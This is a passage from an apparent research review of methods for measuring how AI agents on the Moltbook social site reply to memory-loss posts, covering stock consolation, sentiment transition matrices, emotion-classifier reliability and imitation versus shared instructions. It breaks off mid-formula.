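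Finally, the researcher compares early replies with late ones. Most replies answer the post directly, so the researcher has to order them by time instead of depth. The researcher then splits them in half and subtracts each code's share in the first half from its share in the second. Suppose six of the first ten replies escalate and only two of the last ten do. This drop of 40 percentage points is weak evidence that the thread calmed down, because a gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear about 17% of the time if the 20 replies were in random order.

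Many threads are too short to split into early and late replies. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026), which covers the site's first three and a half days, reports that 39.5% of threads had fewer than five comments. The better approach is to measure the share of each reply type early and late in every thread long enough to split, then average the differences across threads. Each thread should have equal weight, so that one post with thousands of comments does not determine the result. Short threads can still be included in the overall count of each reply type.

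### Counting stock replies

Ritual consolation should leave a trace that software can count, because stock wording repeats. Dube and colleagues divide comments with little substance into three kinds:

- Phatic comments acknowledge another agent socially without making any claim, as a greeting does.
- Automated and promotional comments include spam, signs of bot farming and near-duplicate messages.
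- Default-mode completions nominally answer the text above but only continue it in the most predictable way, and add no information.

Ritual consolation could fall under phatic comments or default-mode completions. However, Dube and colleagues separated the three kinds by reading the keywords and sample comments of each topic, and did not build a separate detector for any of them. They therefore give no count for each kind, and the overall figure comes from a different procedure:

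1. They used BERTopic to sort the English comments into 3,142 topics.
2. For each topic, they calculated the share of comments that nearly duplicate another comment in the same topic.
3. They fitted two overlapping bell curves to these shares, one for topics with few duplicates and one for topics with many. The curves crossed at 0.79.
4. They marked every comment in a topic at or above 0.79 as low in substance.

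This marked 1,354,845 comments, or 47.9% of the total. The paper's higher figure, 62.3%, adds another 408,466 comments (14.4%) that have no topic. Dube and colleagues describe these as typically very short or not in English, and their number exactly matches the number of comments that the language filter did not class as English. The filter found no identifiable language in 132,754 of them, which were often just emoji, but identified another language in the other 275,712. Every comment in Chinese, Spanish or French therefore counts as low in substance in the 62.3% figure. That would include any Chinese replies to XiaoZhuang, even if they contained the best advice in the thread.

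For most purposes 47.9% is the better figure, or 56% if the total includes only English comments. Both figures have a large but unknown error, because nobody has checked the marks against human judgement and the method marks either every comment in a topic or none. If 800 of a topic's 1,000 comments are near-duplicates, the method also marks the 200 original ones. If 700 are near-duplicates, it marks none. A researcher could estimate how often it wrongly marks or misses replies in memory threads by coding a random sample of marked and unmarked replies.

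Holtz counted only exact copies, which he identified by computing a hash, a short code that is the same for identical texts, from each message's full text. By this measure, 34.1% of posts and comments were duplicates. He reports that the seven most frequent templates make up 16.1% of all messages. The counts he lists for them total only 9,639, or 7.5% of the 128,906 posts and comments in his data, so the lower share is safer to use.

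Most of these templates do not offer comfort. They include two versions of a memecoin advertisement, an offer of quick money and a complaint about the energy that text generation uses. Only two look like replies. One opens "this hits different. i've been thinking about this exact" (1,557 times) and the other opens "interesting question" (625 times). Together they make up 1.7% of messages. The first would suit a memory thread, but its opening expresses recognition more than comfort. These counts cover the whole site, so the share of stock replies in memory threads could be higher or lower.

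Exact matching also misses copies with small changes. Holtz checked for these with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two messages share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. The average for pairs of distinct messages was 0.041, and only 0.20% of sampled pairs scored above 0.5. He concludes that agents copied templates word for word rather than adapting them.

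The two versions of Rosa's post in altsoph's account share 26 of their 38 different words, a Jaccard similarity of 0.68, so they count as near-duplicates even though they are distinct under exact matching. The 0.20% of pairs that are near-duplicates could also involve a much larger share of messages. If every variant of a template resembled all the others, one family making up 4.5% of messages would produce 0.20% of pairs, since 0.045 × 0.045 is about 0.002. Ten families of equal size would produce that share if together they made up 14% of messages. Adapted templates may therefore be more common than Holtz suggests.

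Jaccard similarity can also miss formulaic comfort, because replies can express the same idea in different words. "Your files carry you forward" and "The notes keep you alive, friend" offer the same consolation but share only the word "you", so their similarity is 0.1. Lewis found the phrase "Ship of Theseus", the ancient puzzle about whether a ship remains the same after every plank has been replaced, in 258 posts and 600 comments. An agent that cites the puzzle under a memory post may be making a careful argument or repeating a commonplace, and counting words doesn't distinguish the two.

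### The swap test

The swap test measures formulaic comfort directly, by asking whether a reply would fit another memory post equally well. It works as follows:

1. The researcher takes a reply and removes names, quotations and links, which would give away where it came from.
2. The researcher picks the post it answered and four other memory posts in random order. All five should have a similar length and tone, and the researcher should translate everything into one language.
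3. A coder who has not seen the thread guesses which post the reply answered.

A pure guess is right one time in five. If three coders judge each reply and the researcher calls it specific when at least two are right, then about 10% of fully generic replies will pass by luck. For a large sample it is better to correct for luck. Let *s* be the share of replies specific enough that coders always match them correctly, and assume that coders guess on the rest. The share of correct matches, *a*, is then *s* + (1 − *s*)/5, which gives:

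*s* = (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8

If coders match 44% of replies correctly, *s* is 0.30, and about 70% of the replies would fit another memory post as well as their own. That 70% includes generic praise and spam, so to estimate ritual consolation, the researcher should multiply it only by the number of replies that offer comfort.

A reply can be specific to its author without being specific to the post. The writer of Astral Codex Ten had an agent that commented on a post about the gap between sessions. When asked whether it had meant the comment, the agent said the comment "wasn't generic" because it tied the question to the agent's current work, debugging files for a game modification. That work is unrelated to the post, so the comment might fit under many other memory posts and fail the swap test. But no other agent would have written it, so it is hardly stock wording. Coders should therefore also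 judge whether another agent could have written the same reply, and use the ritual code only when the reply fits other posts and other authors. The agent's own account can't replace this judgment, because it is more text from the same model.

The swap test can also pass copied replies. Dube and colleagues describe the comments on a post that recommended meditation to agents stressed by "context compression amnesia". One agent posted the same promotional link there four times, along with the remark "Forgetting improves retrieval" and copied praise for the post's plan to repeat a mantra 108 times. The remark would fit any post about memory, but the praise would pass the test because a coder could match it to its post by the mantra. Researchers therefore also need the duplicate count to catch copied praise that refers to the right post.

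Memory words are also too common to identify a tailored reply. Holtz found at least one word from a list of memory terms in 31.2% of distinct messages. Loose words on the list, such as "state" and "store", inflate that figure, but not enough to change the conclusion.

Software can run a rough version of the swap test on many more replies than people can read. It compares each reply's embedding with the embeddings of the post it answers and 100 other memory posts, then ranks the posts by similarity to the reply. The post it answers should rank near the top if the reply is specific, but could rank anywhere if the reply is generic. The researcher can choose the cut-off by running the program on replies that people have already judged.

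## Measuring whether distress passes from post to reply

No published study measures how tone passes from post to reply in memory threads, but two research teams have measured it for Moltbook as a whole. One found that most replies to negative texts are neutral, while the other found that fear is the most common emotion in replies to almost every kind of post. The teams counted replies differently, and much of the writing that the second team's software labelled "fear" isn't fearful, which may explain why the results seem to conflict.

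### The transition matrix

Both teams used a transition matrix, a table with one row for each tone a text can have and one column for each tone its replies can have. To build one, a researcher pairs every reply with its parent, the post or comment it answers. The researcher then labels the tone of both texts and counts the pairs. Each cell is a share of its row:

P(reply has tone *r*, given that the parent has tone *p*) = *N*(*p* → *r*) / *N*(*p*)

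Here *N*(*p* → *r*) is the number of replies with tone *r* to parents with tone *p*, and *N*(*p*) is the total number of replies to those parents. If negative parents receive ten replies, of which three are negative, five neutral and two positive, the negative row is 30%, 50%, 20%. Negative persistence is the share of replies to negative parents that are also negative, or 30% in this example. Neutralisation is the share that are neutral, or 50%.

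A row of the matrix means little unless it is compared with the others. For example, negative persistence of 30% would not be a sign of spreading distress if 30% of the replies to cheerful posts were negative too. The matrix also leaves out every text that got no reply, which is a large omission on Moltbook, where about nine in ten comments went unanswered in the first week.

### Sentiment in 1.5 million comments

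For *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026) built their matrix from the Moltbook Observatory Archive. Their copy runs from 27 January to 6 May 2026 and holds 2,894,804 posts by 177,496 agents and 1,479,965 comments by 20,309 agents. They labelled every text negative, neutral or positive with a sentiment classifier, a language model trained to sort texts by tone. They chose the classifier by testing four candidates on 300 Moltbook texts they had labelled by hand. The best, CardiffNLP's Twitter-RoBERTa, matched the human labels on 84% of the texts (kappa = 0.76), while the other three matched on 39% to 62%.

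| Texts | Number | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 2,894,804 | 8.04% | 79.80% | 12.17% |
| All comments | 1,479,965 | 19.61% | 53.80% | 26.60% |
| First replies | 1,290,524 | 19.56% | 52.75% | 27.69% |
| Later replies | 189,441 | 19.92% | 60.92% | 19.17% |

First replies appear to be comments that answer a post directly, and later replies comments that answer another comment.

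Negative posts attracted an average of 1.54 comments each, compared with 0.43 for neutral posts and 0.38 for positive ones. Feed ranking may account for some of the 3.6-fold difference between negative and neutral posts, and spam probably accounts for some too. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, found that 57.2% of the million posts in their January and February data were commands for minting a token called mbc-20, written in a fixed machine-readable format. Agents published 356,389 of them on 9 February alone. Assuming that the archive holds all of these posts, that the classifier labelled them neutral and that nobody commented on them, leaving them out would reduce the ratio from 3.6 to about 2.7.

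The matrix itself covers all the comments together:

| Tone of the parent | Negative reply | Neutral reply | Positive reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 11.34% | 43.58% | 45.08% |
| Neutral | 17.37% | 55.64% | 27.00% |
| Negative | 29.67% | 53.36% | 16.97% |

Ben chaabane and colleagues conclude that negative posts attract attention but that replies mostly neutralise the negativity instead of amplifying it. They had predicted negative persistence below 50% and neutralisation above 50%, and the data matched both predictions. The first was easy to meet because only about a fifth of all comments are negative.

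### How much the parent's tone matters

Neutral replies are slightly less common after negative texts (53.4%) than after neutral ones (55.6%), contrary to what the word "neutralisation" suggests. The balance among the remaining replies does change with the parent text, with negative replies 2.6 times as common after negative texts as after positive ones.

Ben chaabane and colleagues ran two shuffle tests. In the first, they kept the parent posts in place and randomly reassigned the reply labels, which breaks any link between the two. In the second, they shuffled which parent each reply belonged to.

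| Replies to negative texts | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 29.67% | 53.36% | 16.97% |
| Reply labels shuffled | 19.56% | 53.74% | 26.70% |
| Parents shuffled | 19.67% | 53.80% | 26.53% |
| Busiest 10% of agents removed | 23.46% | 55.52% | 21.02% |

Replies are neutral equally often whether or not they answer a negative text, so neutralisation reflects how agents on the site usually write. A negative parent text adds about ten negative replies in every hundred, which replace positive ones. The researchers also divide the share of positive replies to negative texts by the share of negative replies to positive texts, and treat a result above 1 as a sign of recovery. Their ratio is 1.50, but it would be about 1.36 even if the parent's tone had no influence, because positive comments outnumber negative ones across the site.

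The ten extra replies don't prove that agents copy one another's tone. A post about a security breach may get replies about security breaches, and the classifier may label both negative because of the subject. A fairer test for memory threads would shuffle replies only among memory posts. If distressed memory posts still received more distressed replies than calm posts did, the subject of memory alone could not explain the difference.

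Removing a small group of busy agents lowered negative persistence by six points (last row of the table), which suggests that they supplied much of the excess. However, removing them also changed the overall share of negative comments, so measuring the remaining excess would require a new shuffle of the reduced data.

### Following the matrix down a thread

The matrix describes one step, from a text to its reply. Applying it twice, as a Markov chain, gives a prediction for two replies down. This assumes that a reply's tone depends only on the tone of the text directly above it and that the same matrix holds at every depth. The predictions in this part are calculations from the published figures. Ben chaabane and colleagues do not report them.

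A negative text can lead to a negative text two replies later by three routes:

- The first reply is negative, then the second is negative: 0.2967 × 0.2967 = 0.088
- The first reply is neutral, then the second is negative: 0.5336 × 0.1737 = 0.093
- The first reply is positive, then the second is negative: 0.1697 × 0.1134 = 0.019

After a negative post, the model predicts that the second reply will be negative in 20.0% of cases, neutral in 52.9% and positive in 27.1%. These shares are close to the average for all comments (19.6%, 53.8% and 26.6%), so under this model a negative post has almost no influence on tone by the second reply. Both replies to a negative post are negative in only 8.8% of cases. After a positive post, the predicted shares for the second reply are 16.0% negative, 49.9% neutral and 34.0% positive. The gap in negative replies between a negative and a positive start is 18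 points after one reply and only 4 after two.

The published figures for first and later replies provide a rough test of this model. Applying the matrix to the tone of all first replies gives a prediction for the comments that answer them:

| Later replies | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the chain (arithmetic) | 18.1% | 51.9% | 30.0% |
| Observed | 19.92% | 60.92% | 19.17% |

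In real threads, the share of neutral replies is about nine percentage points higher than the chain predicts, and the extra neutral replies replace positive ones. The negative share is nearly two points higher than predicted and slightly higher than among first replies. Positive comments become less common further down a thread, but about a fifth of comments remain negative, so the drift toward neutral wording is not evidence that distress subsides.

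Selection by tone alone can't explain the difference, even if agents answer an unusual selection of first replies. The highest neutral share in any row of the matrix is 55.64%, so no mixture of negative, neutral and positive parents could produce 60.92%. Replies to comments must follow a different matrix from replies to posts. The published matrix mainly describes how agents answer posts, because about 87% of the pairs behind it are first replies. A study of memory threads should build one matrix for replies to posts and another for replies to comments.

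The number of replies also limits how far distress can spread. For distress to keep spreading down a thread, each distressed comment would have to produce at least one more on average. The archive has 0.128 later replies for each comment. If 30% of its replies are negative, a negative comment produces about 0.04 negative replies. Even if negative comments attracted 3.6 times as many replies as average, the figure would be only 0.14. The archive is missing many comments, but the corpus of Dube and colleagues has an even lower ratio, about 0.05 replies per comment.

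Distress can still spread from one post to many direct replies. Negative posts receive an average of 1.54 comments, 29.67% of which are negative, so each negative post has about 0.46 negative comments, compared with 0.07 for a neutral post. Most of this sixfold difference comes from the larger number of comments, not their tone. The absolute numbers are too low because the archive is missing comments, and the ratio is reliable only if it missed them at similar rates on negative and neutral posts.

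### From one day to the next

Distress might also carry over from one day's posts to the next day's comments. To look for this, Ben chaabane and colleagues scored each negative text −1, each neutral text 0 and each positive text +1, then averaged the scores for each day. The correlation between the tone of posts and comments was 0.550 on the same day and 0.540 between one day's posts and the next day's comments. They shuffled the order of the days to test whether the next-day correlation was stronger and found no sign that it was (*p* = 0.58).

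They take this as little evidence of delayed spread. That fits how a heartbeat works, since nothing from the feed enters an agent's memory files unless the agent writes it there. But the test would miss a delayed effect that was no stronger than the immediate one. Correlations for neighbouring days would also be similar if the site's tone changed slowly. A better test would check whether yesterday's posts help predict today's comments after controlling for today's posts.

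They also looked at how quickly the site recovered from its most negative days, defined as the lowest tenth by average post tone. The average was −0.0787 on those days, −0.0741 a day later and −0.0709 three days later. They call this partial support for a quick return to normal, but caution that the worst day, 1 May, came near the end of their data. After three days, the tone had closed only about 9% of the gap to the overall average of 0.0112, and it was still just below −0.0707, the cut-off for the lowest tenth. The figures look more like a long negative spell than a series of shocks that passed quickly.

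### A matrix in which fear dominates

Dube and colleagues built their matrix from emotion labels instead of sentiment, using only direct replies to posts. Their classifier labels each text as anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or neutral. Between 68% and 76% of replies were neutral, whatever the emotion of the post. To make the other emotions visible, they removed neutral posts and replies and rescaled each row to total 100%.

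| Emotion of the post | Replies labelled fear | Replies with the same emotion as the post |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Disgust | 40.8% | 12.1% |
| Anger | 40.7% | 15.7% |
| Sadness | 38.0% | 11.0% |
| Joy | 32.3% | 43.2% |

The paper reports that fear was the most common non-neutral reply to every emotion, with a share between 32% and 48%. But its own figures show that joyful posts drew more joy than fear. The claim holds for the other emotions, so fear on the site seems to draw more fear and to spread to replies to nearly every other emotion.

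Fear follows fear much less often once neutral replies are counted. If 68% to 76% of direct replies are neutral, fearful replies make up 11% to 15% of all direct replies to fearful posts (47.8% of the remaining 24% to 32%). Joyful replies, which were 22.9% of the non-neutral replies to fearful posts, make up 5% to 7%. Conversely, if Ben chaabane and colleagues had removed neutral replies from their own negative row, negative persistence would have been 29.67 / (29.67 + 16.97), or 64%, and the same replies would have seemed to show that negativity breeds negativity.

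Fear is also common in replies generally, making up 43.0% of all non-neutral comments in the corpus of Dube and colleagues. The share after fearful posts is 47.8%, less than five points higher, so a fear label on a reply is weak evidence about the post it answers. They attribute the pattern to the prompts that agents share, which include character files that dwell on impermanence and instructions to be friendly. Stock comments also inflate the fear share. When the researchers left out low-substance texts, fear fell from 42.6% to 25.3% of non-neutral posts and comments, and joy became the most common emotion at 34.1%. The matrix appears to include the low-substance comments.

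### What the fear label catches

Dube and colleagues took about 210 substantive posts that their classifier had marked as fearful, about 30 from each of seven subject areas. They had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 assign each post its main trigger from a list of nine.

| Trigger | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Other | 51 | 24.3% |
| Existential anxiety | 41 | 19.5% |
| Uncertainty | 29 | 13.8% |
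| Expressions of concern | 27 | 12.9% |
| Social criticism | 15 | 7.1% |
| Helplessness | 14 | 6.7% |
| Technical risk | 13 | 6.2% |
| Urgency or threat | 13 | 6.2% |
| Apocalyptic talk | 7 | 3.3% |

The paper describes existential anxiety as the largest category, but "other" is larger, and almost a quarter of the posts fit none of the named categories. Uncertainty and expressions of concern together account for another 27%, and many of these posts may only be hedged or cautious. Existential anxiety, helplessness and apocalyptic talk, the triggers closest to the distress in memory threads, add up to 30%.

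These shares don't describe the site as a whole, because the sample gives every subject area equal weight. Philosophy and opinion made up a seventh of the sample but only about a tenth of substantive posts. The audit also covers posts but not replies, and the researchers do not report checking the model's choices by hand. Still, the audit supports their view that the classifier, which learned from human writing, often responds to tentative or qualified wording. Language models hedge often, so the classifier could apply a fear label to a sentence about file storage, such as "I can't be certain that my notes are complete."

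Comforting replies can also be labelled as fearful. *AI in Mental Health* (2025) reports emotion scores for eight language models' answers to questions about depression, anxiety and stress. The answers averaged 0.616 for fear and 0.653 for optimism, probably because an answer that reassures someone usually mentions what they are afraid of. Similarly, "Losing a session is frightening, but your notes are safe" could be counted as a fearful reply to a fearful post, even though it is meant to calm the author.

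### How far to trust the classifiers

Dube and colleagues compared their emotion labels with the majority view of human reviewers. The two matched on 50.5% of posts and 63.6% of comments, with kappa just above 0.2 for both. Most disagreements were between fear and neutral or between joy and neutral. Removing neutral texts therefore makes the matrix depend heavily on how the classifier separates neutral from emotional texts, which is where it is least reliable. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) cites a reported accuracy of 66% for what is probably the same classifier, on a test set with equal numbers of each emotion, where guessing would score about 14%.

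Li and colleagues seem to have used the same model on posts from the first week. It labelled 1.85% of all posts as fearful, or about 9% of the non-neutral ones, compared with 40.3% of non-neutral posts in Dube and colleagues' corpus. The samples cover different periods and the teams prepared the texts differently, but neither difference clearly explains a fourfold gap. Anyone who plans to use fear labels on memory threads should first try to reproduce both figures on the posts the two datasets share.

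Distress is hard to measure partly because the share of texts a classifier labels fearful depends on the texts it was trained on. Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, compared classifiers trained on different collections of human writing by running them on the same 2,765 social media texts. One labelled 70.8% of the texts fearful and another only 7.6%, yet the two ranked the texts in nearly the same order (rank correlation = 0.90). Much of the gap came from how common fear was in each training collection. A figure such as "43% of emotional comments are fearful" therefore depends heavily on the choice of classifier, while a claim that one reply is more fearful than another is somewhat safer. To measure escalation, a researcher could ignore the labels and compare each reply's fear score with the score of the post or comment it answers.

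Classifiers can agree with each other and still be wrong. When Öhman and Koufakou moved classifiers from one collection to another, the classifiers lost 55% of their ability to separate the texts that human annotators had marked from those they hadn't. A small hand-labelled sample can help. Choosing a new cut-off on 115 labelled texts raised one classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.023 to 0.562, compared with 0.702 for a classifier trained on the target collection. For another pair of collections, a new cut-off made no difference.

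Humans wrote all of those texts. Alsadhan (*Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, 2026) had six language models write tweets that conveyed a given emotion without naming it, and found that classifiers trained on human texts performed poorly on them. This is a reason for caution in using such classifiers on Moltbook posts, though the ban on emotion words probably made the tweets harder to classify than ordinary posts. The models also date from early 2025 or before.

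The sentiment labels of Ben chaabane and colleagues are better supported because they tested their classifier on Moltbook texts. But the published accuracy and kappa imply a chance agreement of about one third, so the 300 test texts probably contained similar numbers of negative, neutral and positive examples. Negative texts are much rarer on the site, so false positives make up a larger share of the texts labelled negative there. If the classifier catches 84% of negative comments and wrongly labels 8% of the others as negative, a true negative share of about 15% would produce the observed 19.6%, and about a third of the comments labelled negative would be mislabelled.

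Random mistakes of this kind put texts of different tones in the same row, which makes the rows look more alike than they are. True negative persistence could therefore be higher than 29.67%. Mistakes that parent and reply share make persistence look higher than it is. For example, if a reply quotes a gloomy line from the post to disagree with it, the classifier may label both negative. Hand-coding a sample of pairs from memory threads would show which kind of error is larger.

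### From tone labels to escalation and calm

Even perfectly accurate sentiment labels would not show whether a memory thread was moving toward despair, because a human reader can assign different codes to transitions of the same kind.

| From a negative text to | Share of replies, whole site | Replies that could fall here |
|---|---|---|
| A negative reply | 29.67% | Escalation, an echo of the same distress, a rebuff |
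| A neutral reply | 53.36% | Practical advice, plainly worded equanimity, evasion, advertising |
| A positive reply | 16.97% | Ritual consolation, warmly worded equanimity, stock praise |

If the labels are right, at most about 30% of replies to negative texts on the site are escalation. The true share must be lower, since the 30% also includes echoes and rebuffs. A negative label doesn't measure intensity, so it can't distinguish "I lost my notes too" from "We die every night and nobody comes". The emotion matrix is even less precise. Between 11% and 15% of direct replies to fearful posts are also labelled fearful, but some of those are hedged advice or reassurance, and some escalation may be labelled as another emotion, such as sadness.

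Escalation can also start from a neutral post, as when an agent describes a session reset in flat technical language and a reply calls the reset a death. This could be the more common route in memory threads. In Li and colleagues' consciousness and identity theme, which includes many posts about the gap between sessions, 75.36% of posts were neutral, 13.82% positive and 10.82% negative. If memory posts had the same mixture and followed the platform-wide matrix, about three quarters of all negative replies would be to neutral posts. If negative posts also attracted 3.6 times as many comments, the share would still be about half. A study of only the replies to distressed posts would therefore miss much of the distress.

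Feng and colleagues looked only at open hostility toward another agent, using a language model to mark every text that contained it. After a hostile post, 13.7% of the comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% after other posts. After a hostile early comment, 25.9% of the replies were hostile, compared with 11.1% otherwise. In relative terms, hostility therefore passes from post to comment more strongly than negative sentiment does, though most comments on hostile posts were not hostile. Most hostile comments received no reply, and the replies that did come were mostly neutral. These figures could help estimate how rebuffs spread in memory threads, but they don't measure distress.

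Calm is harder to measure than escalation. Ben chaabane and colleagues warn that a neutral reply may be helpful, evasive, bland or simply less emotional. An agent that has lost a week of notes might be told "Save them to a dated file", "The files still describe your work, so little of it is gone" or "Interesting. What model do you run on?" All three replies could be labelled neutral, but only the second shows equanimity. Positive labels are no more reliable as a measure of calm, because stock phrases of comfort may also count as positive.

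The labels can still save a lot of reading if people code a sample from each cell of the matrix. Suppose a researcher builds a matrix for memory threads, finds the same 29.67% negative persistence, and reads 200 of those negative replies at random. If 60 of them are escalation, then escalation makes up about 8.9% of replies to negative memory posts (0.30 × 29.67%), with a sampling margin of about two points either way. Samples from the neutral and positive columns would give the shares of equanimity and ritual consolation in the same way. Each sample should draw on many threads and include only a few replies from any one agent.

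## Telling imitation of peers from shared instructions

When two agents answer a memory post with the same consoling thought, the later one may have read the earlier reply and repeated it, or both may run on the same model, load the same default SOUL.md and produce the thought separately. Either explanation would fit the finding that a negative text gets about ten more negative replies per hundred than chance would give. The shuffle tests behind that figure can't distinguish the two, because they show only that the tone of replies is correlated with the tone of the texts they answer, a limit that Ben chaabane and colleagues acknowledge.

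In human networks, members of a group may be alike because contact has changed them (influence) or because similar people joined the same group (selection). *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Shalizi and Thomas that observational data generally cannot separate the two. On Moltbook, agents can also resemble one another without any contact, by loading the same text.

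### What evidence would separate them

The two explanations make different predictions about reply order, about an agent's later writing and about agents that never saw the thread.

| Evidence | If agents copy one another | If agents only share a model and files |
|---|---|---|
| Order within a thread | Replies are more alike when the later writer could have read the earlier one | Replies are equally alike either way |
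| Writing after exposure | The agent's later texts stay closer to the thread, if the influence lasts | No change |
| Agents that never saw the thread | They write differently about the same subject | They write much the same |

Reply order is the easiest of these to study because every comment has a timestamp. If agents copy earlier replies, pairs posted an hour apart should be more alike than pairs posted within a few seconds of each other. After an hour, the later writer could have read the earlier reply, but within a few seconds neither writer is likely to have read the other's. Testing whether replies look more like the ones before them than the ones after wouldn't detect copying, because similarity is symmetric and the two averages over all pairs in a thread are identical. An operator may run several agents that post at the same moment, so the researcher should drop pairs with a common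 owner. The agent profiles that Dube and colleagues released include an owner identifier.

Repeated posts such as Rosa's allow another comparison because each copy can collect its own replies. Suppose a researcher finds 40 copies of one memory post, half with a distressed first reply and half with a calm one. If 35% of the later replies are distressed in the first group and 20% in the second, the wording of the post can't explain the gap. Later agents may have picked up the tone of the first reply, different agents may have been active at different hours, or both. The researcher should therefore compare copies from the same time of day.

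A researcher can test whether a thread has a lasting influence on an agent by comparing the agent's writing from before and after it read the thread. Finding no change would rule out only a lasting influence, because the agent could still have echoed a despairing thread in one reply and written as usual an hour later.

Agents that never saw the thread are hard to identify, because the public data show which agents commented but not which ones read it. Texts about forgetting that agents wrote before the thread existed are a safer comparison. If these contain the same consolations in similar proportions, agents did not need the thread to produce them.

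### The Architecture-Constrained Communication account

Dube and colleagues favour shared instructions. Their framework, Architecture-Constrained Communication, holds that the patterns in agents' writing follow from what the software puts in the context window at the moment of writing. They describe four mechanisms:

- Production pathways: agents write about what fills their windows, such as their identity, tools and tasks. In a hand-coded sample of 300 posts, 103 were about the agent's own work.
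- Ephemeral conditioning: posts from the feed pass through the window but don't reach the memory files unless the agent saves them. Together with standing instructions to engage, this produces many generic comments and few long exchanges.
- Premise-driven self-reasoning: the identity files describe the agent as impermanent, and the model draws out what that implies.
- Generative reasoning: weaker cues in the window activate patterns from the model's training. One agent, for example, compared checking software to authenticating sayings of the Prophet Muhammad, an idea that none of its files supplied.

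The account relies heavily on a comparison of sizes. The context window of Corvus, the agent inspected, held about 25,300 tokens of fixed text, while a typical post has 200. Across the situations modelled, text from the feed made up between 0.2% and 2.3% of the window.

The third mechanism bears most directly on memory threads. The context window contains SOUL.md's line about waking up fresh, along with other text showing that the agent depends on an operator and has limited memory. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing about death, dependence and memory loss, so it continues these premises much as a person would. Dube and colleagues call the result "existential gravity" and think it acts constantly, because the same premises are near the start of the window in every session.

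When an agent answers a gloomy post, its context window also contains friendliness instructions such as "Welcome them warmly" and "Respond politely with your perspective", along with Moltbook's instructions to engage. Dube and colleagues argue that these instructions affect the reply more than the emotion in the post does. If so, a memory thread can consist of a distressed post and comforting replies even if no agent has picked up either tone from another. This extends their general argument to memory threads, which they did not examine separately.

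### Testing the account

The comparison of sizes is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small share of the window can have a large influence. The reply answers the post, so the post largely determines the reply's subject even if the fixed text is a hundred times as long. The paper's own figures support this. SOUL.md and IDENTITY.md together have only about 710 tokens, less than 3% of the fixed text, and Moltbook's instructions have about 500. The tool descriptions have 8,000, but Dube and colleagues do not attribute the existential talk to them. If influence were proportional to length, the identity files would matter far less than the tool descriptions and only a few times as much as the post.

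Dube and colleagues also argue that the identity files outweigh a post because they come early in the context window, and models give more attention to text at the beginning than in the middle. But an agent fetches a post during the heartbeat, so the post arrives near the end of the window, and a comparison between the beginning and the middle can't show that the identity files outweigh it.

Some agents replied to XiaoZhuang's post in Chinese and others in English, which suggests that a short text can have a large effect. Astral Codex Ten thinks some models followed the language of the post and others kept their default. If so, a single post determined the language of some replies, while the fixed text determined the language of others. But some of the agents that replied in Chinese may have had Chinese-speaking operators, in which case Chinese was already their default.

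The evidence on the fixed text comes from one agent, and Dube and colleagues acknowledge that other agents may have different models or identity files. They read the software and matched its features to patterns in the posts, but did not change it to see what would happen. They make testable predictions, for example that a shorter SOUL.md should reduce the share of posts in which agents discuss themselves, and that weaker friendliness instructions should make fearful replies to fearful posts more common.

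Until someone runs such tests, the model's training remains another possible explanation. Chat models tend to be agreeable without any instructions from Moltbook, and two copies of Anthropic's model Claude have drifted into talk of cosmic bliss when asked to discuss whatever they liked. Astral Codex Ten also reports that comments by its author's own agent closely resembled the others on the site. An agent can therefore write in the local style without having been a member for long, but that style could have come from the model, the instructions or the threads the agent had just read.

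The influence of the identity files also seems to vary by topic. Agents discussed themselves in 46.6% of posts on community and social topics but only 1.4% of posts on lifestyle and wellness. Dube and colleagues explain the variation by the amount of identity-related material in the context window, but they measured only Corvus's. Some of the variation is also automatic, because posts that introduce an agent to the community are by definition about that agent.

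Their framework predicts that the patterns will last as long as the software stays the same. But Exame found that posts with terms for consciousness and existence had become much rarer by the autumn. This counts against the framework if most agents still loaded the default identity files. The comparison isn't a clean test, though, because a few accounts dominated the later sample and OpenClaw had changed its rules for when sessions end.

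### Do friendly instructions soften the replies?

The emotion data only partly support this part of the account. Dube and colleagues write that agents "do not echo the emotional register" of posts, but in their matrix fearful posts drew about twice as much fear as joy, and joyful posts drew more joy than fear. Instructions to be warm should also have produced more joy than fear in replies to sad and angry posts, but those replies showed more fear than joy. The classifier tends to label cautious wording as fear, which may explain some of this. If so, the emotion labels can neither confirm nor refute the softening.

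Sentiment counts are no clearer. Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, found that 37% of 3,050 posts were positive and 8% negative, compared with 49% and 5% of 5,839 comments. That fits the idea of friendly replies. But in the much larger archive that Ben chaabane and colleagues used, comments were more often positive than posts and also more often negative. The ratio of positive to negative was similar, at about 1.5 for posts and 1.4 for comments. The softening claim also requires positive comments to answer negative posts, and Ting and colleagues didn't check whether they did.

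### Whether agents change after contact

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) has the most direct tests of lasting influence. It uses the same data as Lewis, which run to 8 February, and compares posts by the similarity of their embeddings.

| Question | What they measured | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do agents drift toward the site's average? | Change in similarity to the average of all posts, from the first half of an agent's posts to the second half | No change | Distribution centres on zero |
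| Do agents adapt to votes? | Whether an agent's next 10 posts move toward its best-scoring recent posts and away from its worst | The same posts with shuffled scores | Centres on zero and largely overlaps the comparison |
| Do agents move toward posts they comment on? | Change in similarity to that post, from the 20 posts before the comment to the 20 after | A random post from the same day | Centres on zero and largely overlaps the comparison |

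The drift test covered agents with at least ten posts. An agent's average post changed modestly over time. The most active agents changed least, but they may appear more stable partly because an average of many posts is less noisy than an average of a few. The changes had no common direction, so agents weren't all moving toward the same subjects.

For the vote test, Li, Li and Zhou divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups of ten. In each group they picked out the 30% with the highest net score (upvotes minus downvotes) and the 30% with the lowest. They then calculated what they call net progress:

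net progress = (change in distance from the worst posts) − (change in distance from the best posts)

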